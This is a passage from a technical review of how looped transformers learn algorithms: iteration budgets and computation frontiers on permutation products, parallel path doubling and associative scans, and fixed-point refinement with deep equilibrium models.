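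Mylonas and Spyropoulos got a network to follow insertion sort, but they had to build in much of the algorithm. Their second network could move numbers only between neighbouring positions, received the result of every comparison, and had to convert its state into one of six predefined roles per position after each iteration. Training supervised every change of role and every movement of a number. After training on lists of 16, the network sorted lists of 64 and 128 perfectly. Without additional direct training on when each insertion was complete, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16.

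## The view that training sets how much each iteration does

When looped transformers learn to walk around a cycle, they cover about one hop per iteration if they have as many iterations as hops, and several hops per iteration if they have fewer iterations. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on other tasks and expressed it as a numerical rule. In their models, each iteration solves just enough of the input to finish within the number of iterations used in training.

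### Prefix products and the computation frontier

Their main task is to combine a sequence of reorderings. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the input lists three moves, which swap the first two places, then the last two, then the first two again. The order becomes BAC, then BCA, then CBA. At every position of the input, the model must give the combined effect of all the moves so far, called a prefix product. The order of the moves matters, since making the second move before the first would give CAB instead of BCA.

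These moves belong to a group, a set in which any two members combine into another member and every member can be undone. Zhang and colleagues used the larger groups S₄ and A₅ from their generalization tests, and also S₅, which contains all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Prefix parity is the same task with a group of two members, "flip" and "leave alone". The serial method applies the next move to the product at the previous position, so each step is one multiplication.

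Zhang and colleagues applied the output head after every iteration and checked which positions were correct. In every model that learned the task on S₄ or A₅, the correct answers formed an unbroken run from the start of the input. The end of this run, called the computation frontier, advanced at a nearly constant speed of v positions per iteration.

### A speed set by the iteration budget

The rule is

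v ≈ training length / training iterations

A model trained on inputs of length 32 with 16 iterations should therefore solve two positions per iteration. The first two positions should be correct after one iteration, the first 16 after eight, and all 32 after the last. The table compares the rule with measured speeds for inputs of length n.

| Iterations in training | Speed required | Speed on S₄ (median) | Speed on A₅ |
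|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law to 23 models at eight levels of required speed. Measured speed grew as required speed to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the required speed doubles the measured speed.

The frontier had to move at least this fast to reach the end of the input in time. More interestingly, the models were no faster than necessary. With two iterations available per position, the S₄ models used both, although the same architecture can learn to solve four positions in one iteration. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training favours simpler solutions, but they describe the rule as an empirical regularity because they have not shown that faster solutions would be equally easy to learn under the same budget.

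The training schedule helps explain why the frontier moves so evenly. Zhang and colleagues trained on inputs of many lengths, with iterations in proportion to length. Most of their models had no position embeddings, so they could use the order of the moves only if each position attended to itself and earlier positions but not to later ones. With attention restricted in this way, the first eight positions of a 32-move input go through exactly the same calculation as an eight-move input. If the eight-move input gets four iterations, position 8 must be correct after the fourth iteration in both cases. Training on shorter inputs therefore limits how many iterations the models can take to get each position right, and they finish only slightly within that limit.

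Retraining confirms that the number of iterations used in training controls how many positions a model solves per iteration. Zhang and colleagues took four A₅ models that solved one position per iteration and continued training them with fewer iterations, which raised their speed to 2.0. The same change raised four S₄ models from 1.0 to 2.4, and another four slowed from 2.4 to 1.2 when the researchers gave them more iterations.

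The rule holds only between a minimum and a maximum speed. Parity models never ran slower than about 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration, however many iterations they had. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to attention's ability to combine several bits as easily as one, which means a slower method would be no simpler. The A₅ models reached only about 2.5 positions per iteration when the iteration budget required four, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of multiplying in a group of 60 elements. They therefore restate the rule as v ≈ n/T within a range that depends on the task, where v is the number of positions per iteration, n is the training length and T is the number of training iterations.

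When training requires different speeds at different lengths, models learn an intermediate speed. One schedule increased the number of iterations with the logarithm of the length, giving about five iterations for four moves and eight for 32, so the required speed ranged from 0.8 to 4 moves per iteration. Sixteen small S₄ models trained this way had a median speed of 2.00, too slow to finish 32 moves in eight iterations. Models of the same size reached a speed of 4 when every length required it, so capacity was not the obstacle.

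In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, Kolokolov (2026) reports that the schedule also matters in language models. Small models made only minor corrections in later iterations if training sometimes stopped the loop after the first.

### What extra iterations rescue and what they damage

If a model runs out of iterations before its frontier reaches the end, running it for longer should let it solve the remaining positions. The table shows the fraction of positions that three kinds of model got right, averaged over up to three seeds. The S₄ models had the mixed budget, the S₅ models had one iteration per position, and the retrained A₅ models had switched from one iteration per position to the mixed budget.

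| Model and input length | 8 iterations | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄, length 32 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| S₅, length 32 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.99 | not reported |
| S₅, length 64 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Retrained A₅, length 32 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The S₄ models solved most of the remaining positions when they ran for 16 iterations instead of the eight used in training. This differs from extending a model to longer problems, because the inputs did not exceed the training length. The result is also hard to explain if later iterations only refine an existing answer, since the answers at the late positions had been almost all wrong.

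The S₅ models followed the rule almost exactly for the first 32 iterations, the most they had run in training, and then solved fewer positions per iteration than it predicts. At one position per iteration, 16 iterations should solve 0.50 of a 32-move input and 0.25 of a 64-move input, and the measured fractions were 0.51 and 0.26. After 48 iterations, the models should have solved 0.75 of the 64-move input but had solved only 0.64.

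The S₄ and retrained A₅ models became less accurate when they ran long after solving most of the input. A separate experiment by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, suggests why. They trained looped transformers to simulate small machines. Each prompt contained a table of the machine's next state and output for every pair of state and input symbol, followed by a sequence of symbols. The models had one iteration per symbol, and position k became correct at iteration k. When training scored only the last position, accuracy there was 100% after 32 iterations, 61% after 33 and 22% after 64.

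Zhou and colleagues then switched to scoring one randomly chosen position per example, so a model had to keep early answers readable until the final iteration to do well. Accuracy at the last position after 64 iterations rose to 99.8%. The decline therefore depends on what training requires the model to keep. This may also explain Zhang and colleagues' finding that models with tight budgets declined most. That study scored every position after the last iteration, so a model with 32 iterations had to hold its first answer for about 31 of them, and a model with eight for at most seven.

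### Damage from patching

Zhang and colleagues tested whether later positions depend on earlier ones by replacing the state at one position after a chosen iteration, letting the model finish, and recording which answers changed.

Damaging one position at one iteration never changed an earlier position in any of the 72 combinations of position and iteration tested in each of two models. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that attends only to earlier positions cannot pass damage backwards. The effect on later positions is more informative. Those the frontier had already passed kept their answers, while those it had not yet reached inherited the damage. The boundary between the two groups moved at the frontier speed measured from the outputs. The frontier is therefore part of how the model computes its answers, and does not just reflect when the output head can read them.

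Later iterations recomputed solved positions in an A₅ model but left them alone in an S₄ model, although the frontier moved steadily in both. In the A₅ model, which used one iteration per position, replacing a stored answer damaged that position's final answer only 2% of the time, because later iterations repaired it. In two S₄ models and an S₅ model, the damage was permanent at least 95% of the time. When a whole run of solved positions was transplanted from another input, an S₄ model kept the transplanted answers, while the A₅ model replaced 99% of them with the right answers for its own input.

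Zhou and colleagues ran a more exact test. They took two prompts with the same machine but different early symbols, and copied the state at position 8 after iteration 8 from one run into the other. The remaining symbols were the same in both prompts, so the machine's rules determined what every later answer should become. As in Massoli and colleagues' patches, the copied state could not already contain those answers. In each of ten models, the answers at positions 9 to 32 matched the predicted ones exactly for all 237 usable pairs, when each position was read at the iteration that normally solves it. This is very strong evidence that these models use their intermediate results as the serial algorithm prescribes.

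### Prefix sums on a public benchmark

Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on an existing benchmark, in which a network learns prefix parity (there called prefix sums) from 32-bit strings and is then tested on much longer ones. They trained four models with one iteration per bit. Two of them learned a frontier of constant speed and got every bit right on all 64-bit strings and on at least 96% of 128-bit strings, but neither solved any 256-bit strings. The other two models failed at 64 bits.

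Models with the logarithmic schedule also failed on everything longer than 32 bits. The rule predicts this failure, because the schedule gives a 512-bit string only 12 iterations, so the model would have to handle about 43 positions in each. The rule does not predict that the better models would fail between 128 and 256 bits, since they had enough iterations to finish.

An older kind of network, which repeatedly applies a block of convolutional layers, does better on this benchmark. Each layer combines only neighbouring bits. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on 32-bit strings, and the best solved over 97% of 512-bit strings in about 200 iterations. Zhang and colleagues argue that the restriction to neighbours forces a linear frontier and prevents distant positions from interfering with it, as they can with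 attention. That is plausible, but the two kinds of network also differ in size and training.

Bansal and colleagues' results also fit the idea that training sets the speed. Networks trained to answer after exactly 30 iterations needed about 400 iterations for 512 bits, or about 1.3 bits per iteration. Those trained to answer after random, often smaller, numbers of iterations needed about half as many. Whole-string accuracy measures speed only roughly, but the researchers also flipped single bits after a network had finished. The time the network took to correct its answer grew in proportion to the number of bits after the flipped one.

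### Graph walks at different speeds

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* shows that the number of iterations does not always determine how much each iteration does. The researchers trained looped transformers with a two-layer block to follow up to eight edges from a start node in a ten-node graph. Twelve models had eight iterations and five had six. Training scored only the final answer. The researchers then tested the models on eight-hop questions, applying the output head after every iteration and recording the most common prediction across 5,120 examples.

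Of the twelve models with eight iterations, five moved one node per iteration. Two moved two nodes per iteration, reached the answer after five iterations and stayed there. One sped up from one node per iteration to two and then slowed down. The other four paused, jumped or gave no clear reading at some iterations. Among the five models with six iterations, three moved two nodes per iteration, one moved two nodes twice and then one node three times, and one was irregular.

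The models that finished in five iterations were faster than their iteration budget required, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' rule. The training schedules probably explain the difference. These models had the same number of iterations for a one-hop question as for an eight-hop question, so training set no separate deadline for each hop. A model could work through the hops at any speed that reached the answer within the budget, and the speed it learned seems to have depended on its random seed.

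### Choosing the next move of a frozen block

A block that moves one node in some iterations and two in others must take its cue from the hidden state, because its weights never change. The researchers tested this on the six-iteration model that had slowed from two nodes to one. They let it finish an eight-hop question, changed the state, and ran one more iteration:

next state = F(J(h))

Here h is the state after the sixth iteration, F is the frozen block and J is a learned linear map. They trained one version of J to make the model move one node beyond its answer and another to make it move two. J changes the vector at each token separately, so only the block can look up an edge stored at another token.

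The extra iteration moved the model one node forward in 48.2% of cases without J and in 99.6% with the one-hop map. With the two-hop map, it moved the model two nodes forward in 98.2% of cases. The same weights can therefore produce either move, depending on the state they receive. The two-hop move may not consist of two successive lookups inside the block, because the first six iterations might already have joined some pairs of edges.

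Much of this choice depends on attention. An attention head's pattern determines how strongly each position reads from every other, and its values are the contents being read. The researchers ran the same question with each map and swapped the patterns in the block's second layer, keeping each run's own values. Putting the two-hop patterns into the one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The opposite swap raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These figures are averages over three models, which may not be typical because the researchers chose them for having made both kinds of move on their own.

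Another test separated where a head reads from the content it reads. In one graph, node C led to D, and in another it led to E. When the researchers copied the head's attention pattern for reading C's edge from the first graph into the second, the model answered E in 77.8% of eligible cases. When they copied the head's finished output instead, it answered D in 80.9%. The pattern thus selects which record the head reads, whatever that record contains. The researchers found similar effects in the language model Ouro.

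The control quickly becomes less accurate when repeated. Applying the one-hop map before each of several extra iterations gave the correct node in 99.6% of cases after one iteration, 93.6% after two, 57.9% after three and 20.5% after four. With the two-hop map, accuracy fell to 68.1% after two iterations and 23.4% after three. By the eighth iteration, accuracy with either map was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten nodes.

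Training a map for repeated use delayed the decline in accuracy but did not prevent it. On eight-node graphs, maps trained to keep the walk going through iteration 16 were 97.4% accurate over iterations 9 to 16 but 35.1% accurate over iterations 17 to 32.

A model's usual speed also affected which move it could repeat. In the three six-iteration models that normally moved two nodes at a time, applying the two-hop map twice worked in 85% to 98% of cases, but applying the one-hop map twice worked in only 18% to 23%. This suggests that the maps trigger moves the block has already learned rather than adding new ones.

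### Is one step per iteration a special case?

For prefix products, training does set how much each iteration does. A model trained with one iteration per move performs one multiplication per iteration, and models trained with other iteration budgets work at other speeds. A model that advances half a position per iteration still works through the input in order, but it needs two iterations for each step.

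One step per iteration may still work especially well on longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested their S₄ models on 64 moves, twice the training length, with 2.5 times the usual number of iterations. The frontier covered 98% of the input in models with a speed of 1, compared with 55% at a speed of 0.5, 19% at 2 and none at 4. But only two models had a speed of 1, and the extra iterations may have damaged answers that some of the other models had already found.

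Even at this speed, each iteration produces one new answer while still updating the states that hold the last few. Zhou and colleagues froze each position's state at the iteration in which its answer first became readable. In the models that retained answers best, this reduced accuracy at the last position from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing each state two iterations later restored it to 99.8%. Later positions evidently need something that an earlier position's state acquires only after its answer becomes readable.

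Whether every iteration performs the same operation depends on how one describes the operation. If the block applied a single rule at every position, combining the preceding product with the next move once that product is ready, one would expect a steady frontier. The rule would stay the same across iterations, and only the set of ready positions would change. The graph models do not fit this simple description, because the same block can move one node, move two or stay where it is. They are closer to Giannou and colleagues' hand-built computer, where what an iteration does depends on the current instruction.

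Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that small changes to the state of the language model Huginn had nearly the same average effect from one stretch of iterations to another, with a similarity of 0.9991 out of 1. This supports the view that the iterations repeat the same operation on average. However, an average over a thousand prompts can hide differences between individual states, and in the graph models those differences determined whether the model advanced one hop or two.

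The view survives only as a conditional claim that the block repeats an operation as long as the states it receives trigger that operation. Shared weights do not guarantee that it will keep receiving such states. A model's speed on short inputs therefore gives the minimum number of iterations a longer input needs, but does not show whether the model will still perform the same operation in the later iterations.

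## The view that loops can learn parallel algorithms

When the input doubles in length, an algorithm that advances by a fixed amount per iteration needs twice as many iterations, while a parallel algorithm that joins partial results needs only one more. Looped transformers can represent such parallel algorithms, and untied transformers seem to learn them, but there is much less evidence that ordinary looped transformers learn them.

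### Path doubling on the five-node graph

Path doubling finds shortest paths by joining shorter paths end to end. It starts from a table W of the edge lengths between all pairs of nodes, with zero from each node to itself and infinity where there is no edge. One round replaces W with

W²(i, j) = the least value of W(i, k) + W(k, j) over all nodes k

This is matrix multiplication with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of addition. W² gives the shortest distances over paths of at most two edges, and squaring it again covers paths of up to four edges. On the five-node graph from earlier, some entries change as follows.

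| | S to A | S to B | S to C | S to D | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After one squaring | 3 | 1 | 5 | ∞ | 4 |
| After two squarings | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The second squaring finds the distance of 7 from S to D by adding the 3 from S to A and the 4 from A to D. Bellman-Ford needs four rounds to find that distance, and never computes the distance from A to D because it only tracks distances from S. On a path of 1,000 edges, ten squarings would replace 1,000 rounds.

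Path doubling takes fewer rounds than Bellman-Ford, but it does not reduce the amount of work. Squaring the table tries every middle node for every pair, which takes 125 additions here, while a round of Bellman-Ford takes five. Bellman-Ford combines the current distances with the original edges in every round, whereas path doubling combines the current table with itself.

### The associative scan

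The same idea works for products of permutations. In the earlier example, swapping the first two places, then the last two, then the first two again turned ABC into CBA. A fourth move, swapping the last two, gives CAB.

An associative scan combines moves before applying them to the objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, by Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), gives the rule for what position t holds after round r:

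p(t, r) = p(t − 2^(r−1), r − 1) followed by p(t, r − 1)

Here p(t, 0) is move t, and a position near the start combines whatever moves come before it. In the first round, position 4 combines moves 3 and 4, which together send the first object to the end (ABC becomes BCA). Position 2 gets the same result for moves 1 and 2. In the second round, position 4 combines the two pairs, which sends the first object to the end twice and gives CAB. A scan of 32 moves takes five rounds.

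Scans work because the moves can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, apply this to any machine with a finite number of states. Each input symbol acts as a function from the current state to the next one, and these functions can be grouped in the same way as the moves. They prove that a transformer can therefore simulate any such machine with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input length.

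### What logarithmically many iterations can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a looped transformer with fixed weights can decide whether a path connects two nodes in a graph of any size. The transformer has 17 layers before the loop, two in the loop and one after it. For a graph of n nodes, it needs log₂ n iterations, rounded up.

For a graph of n nodes, the input includes n³ blank tokens, one for every triple of nodes (i, k, j). In each iteration, the block's first layer marks a triple if the state records a path from i to k and another from k to j. The second layer then records a path from i to j if any triple that starts at i and ends at j is marked. A graph of 128 nodes needs only seven iterations but about 2.1 million blank tokens.

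Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve this problem at every size unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. Letting it write a logarithmic number of chain-of-thought tokens doesn't remove this limit. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, explain that there are only polynomially many possible texts of that length, so a shallow circuit could follow all of them in parallel.

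Zhu and colleagues prove a related theorem for a graph whose edges are partly in the prompt and partly in the model's weights. Their state is a table R showing which nodes can reach which, and each iteration computes

new R = R or R² or A

where A contains the edges stored in the weights. Attention computes R², and the feed-forward network adds A. If no shortest path has more than D edges, the model needs 1 + log₂ D iterations, rounded up. The extra iteration is there because the stored edges enter the table only at the end of the first one.

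Four iterations, the number used in Ouro, would be enough for paths of eight edges. But the theorem does not apply to Ouro, because the construction lets every token attend to every other, while Ouro's tokens attend only to themselves and earlier ones. The construction also replaces the usual normalization with a threshold that sets every entry to 0 or 1. Zhu and colleagues say the result suggests one way looping could help, but does not explain Ouro's performance.

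Xu and Sato give a more general comparison by describing a calculation as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose arrows show which results each operation uses. Chain of thought can carry out the calculation in a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes. A looped transformer can do it in a number of iterations proportional to the graph's depth, the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. Their theorem assumes that the intermediate results needed at any one time fit in memory proportional to the input length, and it allows a different model for each input length.

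Multiplying eight permutations takes seven multiplications. These have a depth of three if arranged as a tree and a depth of seven if done from left to right, in which case looping has no advantage. A problem can therefore have both a serial and a parallel graph, and the theorem does not predict which one a trained model will use.

### Transformers that merge reachable sets

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that untied transformers can learn something like path doubling. Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer model on directed graphs with no cycles and up to 41 nodes. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them. They designed the training graphs so that simple cues would not reveal the answer and the model had to search up to 20 edges ahead. It solved new graphs of this kind almost perfectly.

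To find out how, they reconstructed the computation on 2,000 inputs. They changed attention weights one at a time to see which affected the answer, then altered parts of the input to see what information those weights depended on.

Saparov and colleagues propose that each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it, or the set of nodes that can reach it. Attention merges these sets. If node 1 can reach node 3, and node 3 can reach node 5, then node 1's new set includes node 5. This happens for all nodes in parallel, so the sets can double in size at every layer. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken chain of merges linked every node on the correct path to the final answer. Merging explained almost all inputs to the trained models, but their method did not find the algorithm in an untrained model.

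Explaining an input in this way does not prove that the sets doubled. A merge counts even if one of the sets contains a single node, which makes it an ordinary one-edge step, and many merges did not use the largest sets available. However, six layers that each added one edge at both ends of the search would cover only about 12 edges, and the model handled 20, so at least some merges must have joined longer paths.

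The models did not learn a fully general doubling algorithm. A model trained on searches of up to 12 edges also solved searches of 13 and 14 edges, but not longer ones. Training also failed more often on larger graphs, and making the model bigger did not solve this.

### Shortcuts for finite-state machines

Some problems have even shorter solutions than a scan. A single layer can compute parity if attention measures the share of ones and the feed-forward network computes whether their number is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers is enough for any machine that can be built from counters and simple memory cells. This result covers products in the group S₄ but not in A₅, which no transformer of constant depth can compute at every length under a standard conjecture.

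They then trained untied transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 machines, including ones based on A₅ and S₅. The inputs had 100 symbols, so a model that processed one symbol per layer could not have finished. For each machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not work out which algorithms the models had learned, although some attention patterns resembled their constructions.

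These solutions were fragile. Accuracy on parity fell on longer strings and on strings with an unusual number of ones, as one would expect in the latter case if the model counted them. When the researchers instead trained a transformer to write out each intermediate state and to favour recent tokens, it learned the serial method and remained perfectly accurate on longer strings.

Merrill and Sabharwal measured how the length that untied transformers can handle grows with depth. They trained models of 6 to 24 layers on products in A₅ and recorded the last position at which the best model of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

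layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

By this line, six layers can handle about 23 moves and 24 layers about 310. If each layer handled a fixed number of moves, 24 layers would handle only about 92. This is good evidence for a parallel method, although accuracy alone does not show which one.

Li and colleagues looked inside language models they had trained on similar permutation products. Some models had learned a scan. Others first computed whether the overall permutation was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible answers, and then used a scan to find the correct one among those left. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, and the method a model learned varied a lot between training runs.

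### A looped block that triples its reach

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained looped models that find connections in parallel, but they chose an architecture that makes this almost unavoidable. Their block uses a simplified form of attention and has no feed-forward network:

H(t+1) = normalize(H(t) · W · H(t)ᵀ · H(t) · V)

H is a table with a row and a column for every node, and W and V are the trained weights. Because H appears three times, each iteration roughly cubes the table. The starting table, P, describes a random walk that stays at the current node at least half the time and otherwise moves to a neighbour. After t iterations, H describes 3^t moves of this walk. The model predicts that two nodes are connected if their entry in H, after scaling, exceeds a threshold.

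Yang and colleagues prove that, from a symmetric starting point and with unlimited data, training effectively adjusts a single number γ:

H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E)

E is a table with the same value in every cell, as if all nodes were connected. If γ is 1, the model computes the random walk exactly. But if the walk takes too few steps to spread through the training graphs, training makes γ slightly smaller than 1, because mixing in some of E reduces the remaining error. At test time, each additional iteration mixes in more of E, until the model predicts connections that do not exist.

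The range of useful iteration counts is limited. A model trained with three iterations on separate 4-node paths solved 16-node paths perfectly with six iterations, but failed with fewer or more. Under Yang and colleagues' formula, quadrupling the path length adds about three iterations, so the number needed grows logarithmically with path length.

The training graphs must also be easy enough for the training budget. The table shows models trained with five iterations.

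| Nodes per training path | 13 | 21 | 34 | 56 | 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest test path solved | 1,000 | 96 | 56 | 31 | 32 |

The models trained on the two longest path lengths could not solve paths of those lengths. With eight training iterations, the model trained on 56-node paths solved every length tested, up to 4,096 nodes. These results are somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues chose the number of test iterations for each model after seeing how it performed. Training can be harder with more iterations. From one starting point, models with six or eight iterations hardly improved, while those with up to four trained normally.

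These experiments show that a looped model can run a parallel algorithm even when the training loss depends only on its final output. They do not show that training would produce this algorithm rather than a serial one, because the block multiplies its state by itself at every iteration and has no separate access to the original edges.

### Why other looped models work serially

On prefix products, Zhang and colleagues' looped models solved the input at a constant speed, while Li and colleagues' untied models learned scans. This difference is probably due more to the depth available for each input than to weight tying.

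The untied models had to compute long products correctly with a fixed number of layers, and a serial method would have needed too many. Zhang and colleagues' models usually had enough iterations to work serially, as did the models of Sesodia and colleagues that took about one hop per iteration. Brinkmann and colleagues' untied model relied on joining parallel climbs only when a path was too long for its six layers.

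However, Zhang and colleagues' models did not learn a scan even when limited to few iterations. Under the logarithmic schedule, the S₄ models still worked serially and could not finish 32 moves in eight iterations, although a scan needs only five rounds.

Weight tying may matter more for a parallel scan, in which each position looks back one place, then two, then four. An untied layer can have its own distance fixed in its weights, but a looped block has to use the hidden state to compute the current distance. Most of Zhang and colleagues' models also had no position embeddings to help with this. In Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, each round takes eight layers with shared weights and four without.

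Path doubling on a graph avoids this difficulty because the same lookup works in every round. A path that ends at C must always be joined to one that starts at C. Looped models might therefore learn path doubling on graphs more easily than scans over sequences.

The models that walked around cycles did not learn path doubling, perhaps because they had to follow only one walk. A serial model can do this with one lookup per hop, while path doubling has to join edges all over the graph and then combine paths of the right lengths, such as four hops and two hops for a six-hop question. Sesodia and colleagues also began training with one-hop questions, which may have favoured single lookups. Some models in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* moved two nodes per iteration, but this distance stayed constant instead of doubling.

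Researchers could separate these explanations by training looped and untied models on the same A₅ products, with position embeddings and the same small effective depth for every length. If only the untied models learned a scan, weight tying would be the likely cause of the looped models' failure.

### What a step-by-step reader would miss

Suppose an observer expects Bellman-Ford and decodes the distances from S in a model that uses path doubling. The distances match the row for round 2 after the first iteration and the row for round 4 after the second. The observer might conclude that the model performs two rounds per iteration. On a larger graph, the third iteration would bring the model to round 8, instead of round 6 as the observer would predict.

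The observer would also miss values that the answer depends on. If someone changed the A-to-D distance from 4 to 1 after the first squaring, the model would output a distance of 4 from S to D instead of 7. An observer who decoded only the distances from S would see nothing wrong until the answer changed.

Scans are even harder to follow from the position that gives the final answer. With eight moves, position 8 holds the combined effect of moves 7 and 8 after the first round, of moves 5 to 8 after the second, and of all eight after the third. Each result is correct, but the first two do not show how the objects were arranged at any point in the sequence. A probe at position 8 looking for the arrangement after each move would generally fail, and the model would seem to produce its answer all at once.

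If the model gives an answer at every position, an observer can apply the output head to all positions after each round. In a parallel scan, the number of solved positions would double with each round instead of growing by a fixed amount. If the model was trained to give only the final answer, the output head may not be able to decode answers at the other positions.

Li and colleagues used a patching test that does not require decoding the partial results. They changed the first move, then restored the original hidden states at the first few positions of one layer and checked whether the original answer returned. In a serial model, the number of positions they must restore grows by one with each layer, because the effect of the first move travels one position at a time. In a scan, the number grows exponentially. The test can show that a model uses a scan, but checking whether a particular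 calculation is correct still requires knowing which moves each position has combined.

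## The view that iterations refine an answer towards a fixed point

On the last of the four views, a looped transformer starts with a rough answer and improves all of it at every iteration until the answer stops changing. Researchers often support this view by showing that a model's hidden state converges. But step-by-step algorithms also converge, so the evidence has to come from how the state changes before it converges.

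### When repetition converges

A fixed point of a block F on input e is a hidden state h* for which F(h*, e) = h*. As *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) points out, a fixed point may exist without repeated application ever reaching it. One condition that guarantees both is that the block is a contraction. This means that there is a constant K below 1 such that, for any two states a and b,

distance from F(a, e) to F(b, e) ≤ K × distance from a to b

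There is then exactly one fixed point, and the iterations approach it from any starting state. After t iterations, the remaining error is at most K^t times the original error.

For example, repeatedly applying the rule x → (x + 1)/2 gives 5, 3, 2 and 1.5 when starting from 9, and −3, −1, 0 and 0.5 when starting from −7. Both sequences approach the fixed point 1, and the error halves each time.

If the update is linear, h(t+1) = M · h(t) + c, the iterations converge from every starting state exactly when the spectral radius of M is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. For a non-linear block, the Jacobian at the fixed point takes the place of M for states near that point. For example, the rule x → −1.5x has a fixed point at 0, but each iteration overshoots 0 and lands farther away. Moving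 only halfway to the new value changes the factor from −1.5 to −0.25, so the iterations converge to 0. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) uses this method, called damping, to stop looped transformers from oscillating.

### Deep equilibrium models

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed in *Deep Equilibrium Models* that networks with shared weights tend to change their state less and less with depth. They proposed solving F(h*, e) = h* directly with a root-finding method, which can reach the fixed point faster than applying F repeatedly. The gradient can be computed from the fixed point alone, whatever path led to it, so training doesn't require storing intermediate states. This reduced memory use by up to 88% in their experiments.

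This is the refinement view in its purest form. An equation defines the answer, and the intermediate states depend on which solver someone uses.

Even so, a fixed point can contain the results of a computation done in stages. Bai and colleagues note that a network with shared weights can reproduce any ordinary deep network if its state is wide enough. It can do this by giving each layer of the original network its own section of the state and computing each section from the one before it. The first section is then correct after one iteration, the second after two, and the whole state stops changing once the last section is correct.

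### Path independence

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a model path independent if its long-run behaviour on an input is the same from every starting state. The rule x → (x + 1)/2 has this property, but x → x + 1 does not, because its result depends on the start and on how long it runs. A useful path-independent model needs input injection. Without it, the input can enter only through the starting state, which has no effect on the model's long-run behaviour.

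Anil and colleagues measure whether a model reaches the same final state from different starting states. They run the model on two inputs until it settles, then run it again on each input, starting from the other input's final state. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's old and new final states. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, while one with a score of 0.32 had an accuracy of 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would cause wrong answers, the second network's accuracy fell to zero and the first network's did not change.

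They also retrained 12 networks that compute prefix sums (prefix parity). Starting half of each batch from random noise made the networks more path independent and more accurate, including on longer strings, as did varying the number of iterations. Penalizing path independence lowered both. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, although varying the number of iterations could also improve accuracy by preventing a network from relying on a fixed count. However, path independence was never the best predictor in the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier.

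### Solving harder problems by running longer

Much of the refinement view comes from experiments on convolutional networks. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained such networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones with more iterations. There were three tasks:

- For prefix sums, they trained on 32-bit strings and tested on strings of 40 and 44 bits.
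- For mazes, they trained on 9 × 9 grids and tested on 13 × 13 grids.
- For chess, they trained on 600,000 easier puzzles and tested on harder ones.

With extra iterations, the networks solved up to about 90% of the longer strings. Networks that didn't share weights across layers never exceeded 53% on 40-bit strings, even with up to 528 layers. Maze networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%. Extra iterations improved chess results only modestly.

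The outputs changed in different ways on the three tasks. In a typical prefix-sum example, the network settled the bits in order from the start of the string, much like the serial algorithm. In a maze example, it marked two routes by the fourth iteration and narrowed them down to the correct one by the seventh. In a chess example, its confidence rose gradually, first about which piece to move and then about where to move it. The maze and chess examples look more like refinement, but each is a single example and shows only what the output head could decode.

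The maze network also kept changing its output after it had reached the answer, and by the ninth iteration several pixels were wrong again. Bansal and colleagues named this problem overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. The first was input injection, which they called recall. The second was progressive training, in which the network runs for a random number of iterations without recording gradients and is then trained to produce the answer after a further random number. This trains the network to improve whatever state it has reached, and discourages it from learning behavior specific to a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

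The original design solved none of the problems on 512-bit strings. Adding input injection was enough to reach the 97% accuracy mentioned earlier, and progressive training roughly halved the iterations needed. Accuracy fell to 90% when training always began from the initial state instead of a random starting point.

On 59 × 59 mazes, networks without input injection failed, while those with it solved 83%. Progressive training raised this to 97%. The networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, and 20 of the failures had only one wrong pixel. On chess, input injection and progressive training improved accuracy by about four percentage points and prevented the decline in accuracy that other networks showed after about 70 iterations.

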